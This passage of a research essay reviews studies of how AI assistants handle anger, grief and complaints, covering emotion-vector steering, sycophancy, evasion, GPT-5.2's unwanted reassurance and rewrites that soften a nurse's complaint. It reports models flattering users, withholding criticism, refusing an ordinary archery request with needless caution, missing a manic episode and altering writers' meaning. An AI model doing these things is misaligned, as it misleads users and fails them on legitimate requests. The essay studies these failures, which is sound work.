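The best evidence of dampening comes from a model's internal activity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "angry", they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the resulting pattern for each emotion an emotion vector.

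Researchers can measure how strongly such a vector is present at any point in a conversation, which shows which emotion concept is influencing the text. They can also add the vector to the model's activity as it writes, or subtract it, which is called steering. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that Claude feels anything.

Researchers gave a set of prompts to Sonnet 4.5 and its base model, and measured emotion vectors just before each reply began. Post-training had strengthened the vectors for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad. It had weakened those for playful, exuberant and enthusiastic, but also those for spiteful and obstinate. Overall, valence and arousal fell. The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally charged questions, with a correlation of 0.90, so this looks like a general change of manner rather than a specific response to upset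 users.

The trained model was less positive than the base model here, which clearly shows dampening without a positivity bias. When a user called it the wisest AI they had ever met, the base model sounded flattered, while the trained model replied that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". Another user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened. The base model began by calling their connection meaningful, and the trained model began with concern about the user's isolation.

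In steering experiments, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Sonnet 4.5 more sycophantic, while subtracting these vectors made it less sycophantic but harsher. One test message came from a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained how people remember coincidences and forget the misses. With "loving" added, it called the paintings "a profound gift". With "calm" subtracted, it swore at the user and told them to see a psychiatrist at once.

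An assistant can therefore be low-arousal without being comforting. Gloom and calm are both low-arousal, but of the two, only calm was among the vectors that made the model tell people what they wanted to hear. Post-training may have made Sonnet 4.5 less sycophantic by moving it away from enthusiasm, although the steering experiments did not test this.

The study has a large gap as evidence for premise 2 because it measured only the tone of the assistant's own replies. An assistant with a subdued tone can still help the nurse write a furious letter. The study also treated post-training as a whole, so the shift could come from written rules or example replies as easily as from raters' preferences.

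Replications have so far confirmed the method of finding emotion vectors more than the finding that training lowers arousal. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found that emotion vectors in two openly available models line up by valence about as well as Claude's do. Arousal came out more weakly, and how weakly depended on the stories used. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) looked for the same structure in a base model but left the comparison with that model's trained version to later work. Whether other companies' training also lowers arousal remains open.

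Other results count against a general dampening. In *Outraged AI* (2025), GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models played a fairness game that people had also played. After an unfair allocation, all four reported more negative emotion and higher arousal than the people did. The models in the money study also often gave ratings close to the ends of the scale, even for small sums.

*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to 406 survey items with people's answers. The models leaned slightly towards kinder and more socially approved answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, this lean mostly appeared during instruction tuning, when a base model learns to follow requests. But the models showed no clear lean on the items classed under "emotional softening".

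In all three cases the model was playing a participant, which may free it to express things it would not express as an assistant, so the results don't refute dampening in assistants. But they show that trained models can still express strong negative feeling when the situation calls for it, so an assistant that writes blandly to an angry user does not do so because it lacks the ability to write otherwise.

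### Criticism that disappears

Sycophantic and evasive responses both leave out criticism. The study by Li and colleagues on affective context comes closest to distinguishing them. It tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, a Llama model and a Qwen model. It used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and 400 from a forum for unpopular opinions.

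Each model commented five times on a post presented as a stranger's, each time under differently worded instructions. The majority verdict counted as the model's independent view. When the same post came from the user, the model received no instructions. Another model, GPT-4.1, labelled the stance of every reply, and its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators on a sample.

One post came from a juror who had recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. The model called this highly unethical when the juror was a stranger. When the juror was the user, it suggested that disclosing the connection might have been better. When the user had also been feeling sad lately, it called the juror's satisfaction understandable.

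On the conflict posts, Claude dropped the smallest share of its critical verdicts when it addressed the user (27.7%), and Llama dropped the largest (46.3%). The models rarely became harsher towards the user. Llama did so in 4% of the cases it had judged leniently, and Claude never did. Claude was by far the strictest judge of strangers, finding fault in 94% of posts, compared with 58% for Qwen.

These percentages probably overstate how much the models flatter people. Only the stranger's version included a request to evaluate the behaviour, so some criticism may be missing from the replies to the user's version just because nobody asked for it. The labels for the conflict posts also recorded only whether the reply implied that the user had done wrong, so a reply that defended the user and one that changed the subject both counted as withholding criticism.

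The opinion posts had four labels: agreement, partial agreement, disagreement and no stance. Models that disagreed with an opinion when it came from a stranger almost never agreed with it when it came from the user, but they did make smaller shifts. Llama shifted toward sycophancy, turning 46.8% of its disagreements into partial agreement and 39.5% of its partial agreements into full agreement. GPT-5 shifted toward evasion, turning 23.5% of its partial agreements and 17.6% of its disagreements into no stance.

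Li and colleagues added a line describing the user's recent mood as angry, sad, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. On the conflict posts, every mood made the models drop more criticism on average. Loneliness raised the rate by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Neither the version with a mood nor the one without it asked for an evaluation, so the missing request cannot explain these differences.

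The user's mood also changed how models replied to the opinion posts. With a cheerful user, models more often agreed or took no stance. With an unhappy or angry user, they shifted strongly towards taking no stance and were generally less likely to agree fully. GPT-4o disagreed with about 38 of the opinions when a stranger held them, and the share of these on which it took no stance rose by 63 percentage points when the user was angry. It also took no stance more often on opinions it had fully agreed with, so an angry user with a sound opinion may lose the model's support as well as its criticism.

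Claude hardly changed on the opinion posts. On the conflict posts, it dropped 16 points more criticism when the user mentioned distress in the conversation than in the version with no mood. It dropped less criticism when the distress came from background information instead.

Li and colleagues found a few recurring tactics in the replies that took no stance. Models picked out the least controversial detail of a post and discussed only that. For example, when one user complained of hypocrisy between political groups and cited hostile comments they had seen, models replied that online discussions can become heated. Gemini often restated the user's opinion and added that the issue was complex, DeepSeek turned to the user's feelings, and GPT-5 asked open-ended questions. Replies without a stance expressed the strongest empathy, but their emotional content matched the user's emotions least.

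The study covered single replies to English-language Reddit posts, so it does not show whether a user who pushed back would get a straight answer or an even more evasive one.

### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy also provides the strongest evidence against the suspicion. If models side with their users, we would expect them to endorse an angry user's anger.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice, accounts of conflicts, and statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The accounts of conflicts were 2,000 Reddit posts chosen because the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

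The researchers then had 800 US adults discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns. Half talked to a model that tended to affirm what they had done, and half to one that didn't. Those who talked to the affirming model felt more in the right afterwards, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. Everyone received one kind of advice or the other, so the experiments cannot separate how much affirmation raised people's confidence from how much criticism lowered it.

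One of these experiments also varied the style of the reply. When the verdict was the same, a warm, human-like reply and a neutral, machine-like one had the same effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. Training a model to be warm may make it agree more, as Ibrahim and colleagues found, but the agreement, not the warmth, influenced people in this experiment. This is a good reason to separate tone from judgement when measuring how assistants affect anger.

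Participants also rated the affirming replies as better and trusted the model more. This is relevant to premise 1 because a model that takes the side of a person with a grievance is rewarded with her approval.

So sycophancy preserves the user's own grievance, but it makes the user less likely to apologise, admit a mistake or criticise their own conduct. An exploratory analysis in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint found that the affirming model less often mentioned the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. If that person has a legitimate complaint against the user, that complaint gets less attention.

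*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes the purest form of this, which it calls moral sycophancy: telling both parties to a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. In one example, a child is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. A model tells the child they did nothing wrong and, when given the mother's version, tells her the same. If the nurse's manager consults an assistant about the angry message, it may say that the staffing decision was reasonable under the circumstances. Assistants would then have encouraged the nurse to complain and the manager to ignore her. The paper mainly finds that sycophancy varies with how people access a model, so rates measured through programming interfaces, as Li and colleagues' were, may differ from those in consumer apps.

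Models can side with someone without encouraging them to act. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, compared eight models with human advisers on 3,027 personal questions. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for the humans, and used hedged or indirect language in 87%, compared with 20%. In 53% of replies, the models suggested only ways of coping or thinking that would leave the situation unchanged, compared with 17% for the humans.

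One question came from someone whose partner had taken up vaping and seemed to lie about everything. The human adviser wrote "End it", while GPT-4o recommended open communication and professional help. The researchers acknowledge that the human answers are not a gold standard, and strangers on the internet may be too quick to recommend a breakup. Still, the gap means that one reply can endorse a person's feelings and steer her away from doing anything about them, as when a nurse is told that her anger is completely understandable and then given a breathing exercise.

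### Which expression each tendency puts at risk

| Tendency | Likely effect on the nurse's angry message | Expression most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity bias | Adds hope or a silver lining | Grief, pessimism and unfavourable verdicts |
| Dampening | Lowers the intensity, whether or not it is warranted | Fury and alarm, but also joy |
| Sycophancy | Endorses and perhaps strengthens the accusation | The user's own apologies and self-criticism, and other people's complaints about her |
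| Evasion | Neither supports nor disputes the accusation | Criticism and dissent from people unsure of their ground |

For grieving users, a model's positivity is a greater risk than its sycophancy or evasion. A widow who writes that the house is unbearably quiet has made no claim for an assistant to accept or dodge, so there is little for it to be sycophantic or evasive about. But a hopeful ending to the reply can still make her feel that this is not the place to be sad. There is good evidence that trained models add such endings to text they compose from scratch, but weaker evidence that they add them to replies to mourners.

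Assistants' effect on users' anger is harder to predict. Positivity and dampening would reduce it, sycophancy would increase it, and the same model may do either depending on the message. This is one reason to doubt any general claim that assistants pacify people. Dampening would harm justified anger most directly, because a letter about patients in danger ought to sound alarmed. There is also less evidence for dampening than for the other tendencies, and most of that evidence comes from the internals of one model. Experiments on rewriting can more directly answer the separate question of whether assistants tone down the letters people ask them to edit.

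Evasion is the greatest threat to complaint and dissent. The nurse may already suspect that she is overreacting. If the ward was unsafe, the most useful reply would tell her so and explain why. A sympathetic reply with no verdict leaves her with the same doubt, slightly less energy and nothing to quote to her manager. Evasion is also more common with the people premise 2 is about, since anger and distress made models more evasive in the study by Li and colleagues.

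The evidence on positivity and evasion therefore supports Premise 2, the evidence on dampening supports it weakly, and the evidence on sycophancy counts against it. All of this support is limited because the conflict studies were designed to catch models being too kind. Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts in which the user was in the wrong, and Li and colleagues measured how much criticism of users was missing from responses to the conflict posts. Those measurements cannot show how often a model fails to back someone who is in the right. To measure that, researchers would need complaints that independent judges had already found to be fair, sent by users who sound as angry as the facts would justify.

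## How assistants answer people in distress

People often write about grief without asking for anything. Suppose a widow tells an assistant late at night that her husband Tom died four months ago, and that she shouted at her sister today for saying he is in a better place. She ends with "I don't know how I'm supposed to keep doing this." She may mean that she is exhausted, or that she is thinking of suicide. Whether her case supports Premise 2, that trained models soften, redirect or rewrite negative expression, depends on what the assistant's reply makes it easy or hard for her to write next.

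| Reply | Example | What it leaves room for | What it may close off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | "It makes sense that her words hurt, and that you're worn out." | More about Tom, her sister or the exhaustion | Little, unless nobody asks what her last sentence meant |
| Reassurance | "You're stronger than you feel, and this will get easier." | Hope | Writing that it is not getting easier |
| Reappraisal | "Your sister may have been trying to comfort herself too." | Making up with her sister | Anger at what her sister said |
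| Advice | "You could tell her what you wish she had said." | Taking the complaint to her sister | Grief that has no remedy |
| Redirection | "A grief counsellor could help. If you're in crisis, text 988." | Help the assistant can't give | The rest of the conversation |

(988 is the US crisis line.) The reassuring reply contains a prediction, and if next month is worse, she will have to contradict the assistant to say so. The reappraisal may well be true, since most people who offer platitudes mean well. But it shifts the conversation from how the remark affected her to what her sister intended, and she may feel she can only reply with an apology. Advice could help her raise the complaint with her sister, as in the table, but advice to take a warm bath would address only how she feels.

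Validation does the least to stop her from saying more, but on its own it would be dangerous if she meant suicide. In that case, redirection would be the most important thing the assistant could offer. If she meant only that she was tired, redirection might hurt her more than any other reply.

### What a current model does

Most real replies mix these types. Chi and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models marked which of nine behaviours each reply contained. Their marks agreed substantially with those of two clinically trained raters on a sample of 60 replies.

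Each soothing behaviour, such as calling the feeling understandable or lowering its intensity, appeared in 80–93% of replies. Offering another interpretation, explaining the reaction and gently questioning the person's moral judgement each appeared in 68–85%. Assistants agreed with the person's account of events or judgement of others much less often, and only 19% of replies intensified the emotion.

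This supports premise 2 in a mild form. GPT-5.6 rarely treated distress as improper, but usually tried to reduce it and usually suggested another way of seeing the situation, even though half the posts came from forums for venting. Chi and colleagues studied only first replies, so they could not observe whether anyone would have written less afterwards.

When told to respond as a friend, the model agreed more and reframed less than it did by default, and when told to respond as a therapist, it did the opposite. A widow who asks her assistant to talk like a friend is therefore more likely to hear that her sister was wrong. The 94 US adults who read a sample of the replies rated the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference too small to matter. Ratings like these would give a developer little reason to train for either style, which counts against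 the idea that people always rate the more calming reply higher.

### When positive words misfire

An assistant can also fail a distressed person by trying to cheer her up. *Incongruent Positivity* (Almajed and ALdayel, 2026) describes three ways this happens. A dismissive reply implies that the person is overreacting. In the paper's example, a student overwhelmed by homework is told, "Stop overthinking, try taking a deep breath and move on." A minimizing reply makes the problem seem small by offering generic advice, and an unrealistic reply promises more than the situation allows.

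Incongruent positivity is a positive reply that doesn't fit a particular person's distress. For example, a sentence that suits a bad day at work may be hurtful after a death. This differs from toxic positivity, which is a general insistence on being cheerful whatever happens.

Almajed and ALdayel paired the top-ranked human reply to each of 745 Reddit posts with a reply from a small Llama model. They classed posts from stress and grief forums as severe, and posts from general and romantic advice forums as mild. Two trained annotators labelled each reply. The table uses the figures from the paper's chart because the paper's text assigns several of them to the wrong group.

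| Label | People, mild | Llama, mild | People, severe | Llama, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 11.9% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 15.4% |
| Minimizing | 56.8% | 19.4% | 26.8% | 33.0% |
| Unrealistic | 20.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| None of these | 11.2% | 76.1% | 64.2% | 51.0% |

People answered mild posts much worse than the model did. They did far better on severe posts than on mild ones, while the model did worse. The annotators also chose which reply gave more emotional relief. For mild posts, they chose the model 65.8% of the time and the person 1.6%, but for severe posts they chose the person 50.1% of the time and the model 33.8%. One likely reason is that people answering severe posts often described a similar experience of their own, while the model, which has no such experiences, almost never did.

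The comparison on severe posts is the part that supports premise 2, but it is also the least secure. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement on the three kinds of misfire was 0.88 for mild posts but only 0.31 for severe ones. The model, Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, is also much smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which may respond to grief less clumsily.

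Almajed and ALdayel then trained programs to detect the misfires automatically. The best, a combination of two language classifiers, caught 72% of cases on average across the four labels, but only 45% of its flags were correct. They used it to label replies from two somewhat larger models that they had trained further on supportive conversations. Models trained on emotionally expressive replies minimized more than those trained on replies with little emotion, which suggests that adding feeling to the training examples does not by itself prevent the problem. This result is tentative because the detector is unreliable.

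### "Stop. Take a breath."

In the winter of 2025–26, after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, ChatGPT offered reassurance to people who weren't upset. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, its replies included "you're not broken" and repeated reminders to breathe and "stop spiraling". Some users wrote on Reddit that they had only wanted information and felt "infantilized" by replies written as if they were panicking. Some cancelled their subscriptions.

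Complaints on Reddit are poor evidence of how common a problem is. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a 'step backwards' by disappointed early users* noted at launch that unhappy users are louder than the rest of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Critics also didn't all want a cooler assistant. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, one user wrote that many people there relied on the older model for emotional support and a consistently warm tone.

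But OpenAI agreed with the complaint when it announced a replacement model on 3 March. The announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), described the old model's tone as sometimes overbearing and prone to "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". The company said it was cutting back on phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

The announcement shows how both models answered the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant's reply began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." It then discussed the city's dating scene and added that none of this made the user unlovable. OpenAI presents GPT-5.3 Instant's reply as an improvement because it goes straight to the answer. That reply still says in its first sentence that the trouble is not usually due to something wrong with the person, and near the end it calls the situation "Not a personal failure."

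OpenAI had kept much of the reassurance but removed the implied diagnosis. Telling someone she is not broken implies that she might think she is. The widow might welcome hearing it, but a person who asked an ordinary question learns that the assistant has treated her as fragile, and she may word her next question more carefully to avoid being soothed.

This is direct evidence for premise 2, because a widely used assistant was calming people who had not asked for it. It fits poorly with premise 1, because users disliked the calming and OpenAI says the new model reflects their feedback. It also counts against premise 5, that ordinary feedback does not reveal the loss, though the correction took nearly twelve weeks. The users who complained could tell the model was wrong because they knew they were not panicking. A grieving user who gets the same line can't point to such a clear error, and may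 conclude that she does need to calm down.

OpenAI's safety tests did not reveal the problem. In OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3 Instant, the model that users found infantilizing scored a perfect 1.000 on simulated mental health conversations. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored 0.832, and its replacement, GPT-5.3 Instant, scored 0.985. VentureBeat noted that the replacement also did worse on self-harm, although OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried the model with users.

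### Why ChatGPT had become cautious

For several months before releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI reworked how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced parental controls and plans to send sensitive conversations to the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

The next month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described new training developed with more than 170 clinicians. The training taught the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care. OpenAI also widened access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

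| Area | Weekly users showing signs | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard, before and after | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people whose conversations explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent in a single week. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the scores in the third column, so those scores do not describe everyday use. In roughly a quarter of cases, the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable.

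All these tests involve people who show signs of trouble. A developer who relied on them could see a model get better at helping people in crisis but miss that it had also begun to treat a question about dating as a crisis.

Lawsuits, some of them over suicides, added to the pressure. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a court had combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. A company facing such lawsuits has a strong reason to prefer an unnecessary "take a breath" to a missed warning. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, linked the tone to the lawsuits. The timing fits but does not establish the cause. The old model was also over-cautious with unemotional requests. When a user asked for help with long-distance archery calculations, it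 opened with a long account of what it could not do.

Some overreaction is unavoidable because the conversations OpenAI wants to catch are so rare. The company estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, or 500 in every million. A hypothetical detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would find 450 real cases per million messages and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or 22 for every real case found. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave more than two false alarms for each real case found. OpenAI makes the same point about its own measurements, comparing them to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones.

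Giving twenty-two people an unwanted hotline number may be acceptable if it reaches one person who needs it. But the false alarms would probably go most often to people who write with strong feeling, such as a nurse who says that her job is killing her. Premise 2 is about these people's expression.

### Relief after one exchange

Soothing can also help people. In July 2026, the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* reported five studies with 1,233 participants. Researchers at Manchester and Durham University compared supportive messages written by people with messages from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The messages responded to everyday upsets, such as missing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. The researchers didn't tell participants who had written each message, but many guessed correctly.

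When the situation involved anger or fear, participants found the chatbots' messages more supportive than the human ones, and the chatbots' messages left them feeling calmer or happier. Both worked equally well for sadness. Adding or removing a line acknowledging the person's feelings did not change how helpful a message was. Specific suggestions the person could act on did help, whether a chatbot or a human wrote them.

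These suggestions included breathing techniques, step-by-step reframing and practical next steps. All of them may bring relief, but they affect a complaint differently. Someone who misses a promotion and breathes slowly for five minutes feels better but still doesn't know why she was passed over. If she follows a suggestion to ask her manager for the selection criteria, she may feel better and also find out why. The researchers measured how people felt rather than what they did next, so the result cannot show which kind of relief the chatbots mostly gave.

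Whether the relief is a benefit or a loss therefore depends on what it replaces. Feeling calm about an untidy kitchen is probably a pure gain. The person who missed the promotion may gain a night's sleep but lose the anger that would have made her ask for an explanation, so the relief both helps and harms her. If the calm instead helps her ask well, she benefits from both the sleep and the better request. The grieving widow has nothing to correct, so an hour of relief does her little harm unless it replaces the company of other people.

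Some evidence suggests that chatbots are a poor substitute for human contact. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which exchanging daily messages with a random stranger reduced loneliness over time more than talking to a supportive chatbot did. In *Emotional Support through AI* (Hu, 2026), 279 people vented to what they believed was either an AI or a person, although an AI wrote all the replies. The immediate drops in stress and loneliness were similar in both groups. The experiment had no group that wrote down its troubles and got no answer, so it cannot show how much the replies contributed.

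Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) describes research in which participants rated AI's empathetic replies above human ones but still preferred to receive empathy from a person. Sarah Walker, who worked on the anger and fear study, points out that a chatbot can only suggest a walk, whereas a friend may come along. Psychologists have much more evidence on a separate question, the longer-term effects of venting and of holding feelings back.

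### When validation does harm

An assistant that never soothed or questioned anyone could do worse damage. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a man who, over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, became briefly convinced that he had found a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, which ChatGPT did not point out. The man seems to have been more excited than sad, so an assistant that responded only to expressions of distress could have missed the danger.

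The same thing can happen with fear, as when Claude endorsed some users' stories of persecution. In OpenAI's example of a better reply, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and the assistant acknowledges how scared he is but tells him that no aircraft can do this.

Reassurance can also do less obvious harm. Someone with severe health anxiety may ask whether a headache could be a tumour, feel better when told that it is unlikely, and ask again an hour later. Each answer is accurate and kind, but because it brings relief, the person learns to keep asking instead of learning to live with a little doubt. A friend would eventually get tired and say so. An assistant can answer at any hour, and if it does not remember earlier conversations, it may not detect the repetition.

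A good listener would sometimes redirect or reframe too, so finding either in a model's replies does not prove that the model is suppressing anyone. Chi and colleagues make a similar point about agreement, which can be right when a person has been treated unfairly but wrong when they treat a guess as settled.

### Redirection as protection and as silencing

Redirecting a person to other help protects her when she is in danger or needs something the assistant cannot provide, such as medication or someone to sit with her. But if the assistant redirects her instead of answering what she wrote, it silences her. For example, a nurse might write after a double shift that her job is killing her. A crisis line may help her through the night, but it cannot fix the staffing on her ward, and an assistant that only refers her there is treating her complaint about staffing as a mental health problem.

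An assistant can redirect someone to other help without ending the conversation. OpenAI's sample reply to the frightened man suggests a professional, a friend or the crisis line, then asks which part scares him most. It also contains validation, reassurance, another explanation for what he feels and a breathing exercise, so one message can include all five types in the table.

The assistant could start by asking the widow whether she means that she is exhausted or that she has thought of ending her life. The question takes her seriously either way, and it is a small burden if she is only exhausted. If the assistant gives her a hotline number without asking, it treats her as a suicide risk before finding out whether she is one. She may then leave out the sentence that prompted it next time, and the assistant would miss the warning if she did become suicidal.

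Directing people towards friends and family carries a similar risk. OpenAI's sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI says that the user deserves "connection with others too". That is sensible advice for someone who is withdrawing from other people, but the widow may be writing to an assistant at night because the person she has just talked to told her that Tom is in a better place.

More context could reduce mistakes. OpenAI has since developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. The company reports that in everyday chats users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. In February 2026, OpenAI also said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it would notify when the user might need support. For a person in danger, that could bring help faster than a phone number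 would. But it would also give users a new reason not to share dark thoughts, because doing so might alert their contact.

OpenAI's figures measure how often replies meet its standards, so they cannot show what people do after reading a hotline number. To learn that, researchers would have to follow people who received a hotline number and people who wrote similar messages but got a different reply. They would need to record who called, who got help, and who stopped telling the assistant how they felt.

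## What happens to complaint and criticism when an assistant rewrites them

Researchers can directly test premise 2, that models soften negative expression, by comparing a person's finished complaint with an assistant's rewrite of it. Rewriting also bears on premise 3, that people who use these models then express less or act less, because the manager or regulator sees only the version the person sends.

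AI assistants now write or rewrite many complaints. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that by August 2023 AI had written or substantially changed 15.3% of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator that takes complaints about banks and lenders. The estimated share levelled off at 17.7% in the following year. The method misses AI text that people edited heavily, so the true share may be higher.

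### A complaint, line by line

The message below and its rewrite are invented. A nurse has worked a night shift with twice the usual number of patients, and she asks an assistant to make her message to her manager more professional.

| What the nurse wrote | What the assistant wrote | What the edit does |
|---|---|---|
| "I am furious about last night." | "I wanted to share some concerns about last night." | Changes only the tone |
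| "I had 16 patients instead of 8." | "Patient numbers were higher than usual." | Removes evidence |
| "Two got their antibiotics three hours late because I was alone." | "There were some challenges with medication timing." | Removes the harm and its cause |
| "You knew at noon that the other nurse was off sick, and you called nobody." | "I understand that cover can be hard to arrange." | Removes an accusation and the named culprit, and adds an excuse |
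| "You are putting patients in danger." | "I would welcome a conversation about staffing levels." | Removes an accusation and the named culprit |
| "It's a bloody disgrace." | (deleted) | Changes only the tone |
| "I want a second nurse on tonight." | "It would be great to explore extra support going forward." | Removes a demand and its deadline |
| "If there isn't one, I'll report it to the safety office." | "I'm confident we can find a solution together." | Removes a warning and adds hope |

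Two of the eight edits change only the tone. The manager might have learned something from the nurse's fury, such as how close the nurse is to resigning, but the fury is not a claim about the ward. Each of the other six removes something the manager would have had to deal with, so she could fully answer the new message by suggesting a chat next week.

A calm rewrite can remove the fury and the swearing but keep the evidence, the accusations, the demand and the warning. The assistant could have written: "Last night I had 16 patients instead of 8. Because I was alone, two got their antibiotics three hours late. You knew at noon that the other nurse was off sick, and you did not call anyone. You are putting patients in danger. Please put a second nurse on tonight, or I will report the shortage to the safety office."

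Changing a complaint's tone can also change its content. "Patients are in danger" sounds only slightly calmer than "You are putting patients in danger", but it no longer blames anyone. Some cuts do improve a complaint. If the manager did call an agency at noon, the accusation is false, and the nurse is better off without it. The assistant cannot know whether the manager called, but it can ask the nurse what her accusation is based on.

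### Essays that take no side

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether people express different opinions when an assistant helps them write. They asked 100 US adults to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o-mini, which participants could use as they liked. GPT-4o then classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or neutral.

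The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among people who relied heavily on the assistant than among those who wrote alone. If 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, for example, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

The researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant, but participants chose how much to use it. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 people with access as light users and the other 27 as heavy users. The light users reported that the model had written less than 40% of their text, and the chat records agreed. Twelve of the 55 had not let it write any of the essay. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 with the 45 people without access would have avoided this problem, but the headline result leaves out the light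 users.

The light users' essays resembled those of people who wrote alone. This may be because asking a model for facts or advice changes a person's argument little, or because people with strong opinions preferred to write for themselves.

Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone. This supports premise 5, that ordinary feedback does not reveal the loss, because satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown what the writers reported when asked about it.

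### More positive and more negative at once

The next experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues is closer to the nurse's case, because the writers had already made their arguments. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars, received expert feedback and revised the essay. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same feedback to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

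The students made small changes in various directions, while the models made much larger ones that moved the essays in a common direction. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards support for self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready. Claude, asked to revise for grammar, reversed the student's reason by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready but added "until we can implement them efficiently", which turned the student's doubt about the technology into advice on how to introduce it.

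The researchers report that even minimal edits changed the meaning considerably, but their "minimal" prompt told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. Asking it to correct only the grammar, without the expert's feedback, changed the meaning much less. On one measure of change in meaning, Gemini's rewrites scored 0.35 and its grammar corrections scored 0.04, while GPT-5 mini's scored 0.24 and 0.05. If the nurse asks only for corrections, she will probably get her complaint back nearly intact.

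When the models made general revisions to the essays, the density of positive words rose by 37–54% and the density of negative words by 24–38%. The students' own revisions typically changed either density by less than 5%. The researchers measured each kind of word as a share of all the words in the essay, so both can rise if the share of other words falls. For example, if a 100-word passage goes from 6 positive and 4 negative words to 9 and 5, positive words have risen by 50% and negative words by 25%, while the other words have fallen from 90 to 86.

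The models made room for the extra emotional words partly by cutting pronouns, such as "I" and "you", by 40–60%. They also used 57–90% more adjectives. Word counts do not show whom the negative words are about. "You are putting patients in danger", written to a manager, has one obviously negative word. "The unfortunate shortage raises serious safety concerns" has several but doesn't mention the manager.

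Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models to improve argumentative texts, including the same students' essays, and found no positivity bias. They scored each text's sentiment from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) and counted a change of more than a fifth of the original score as a shift. In their most detailed results, which are for a Llama 3.1 model, 46% of the texts became more negative, 27% became more positive, and 26% did not shift.

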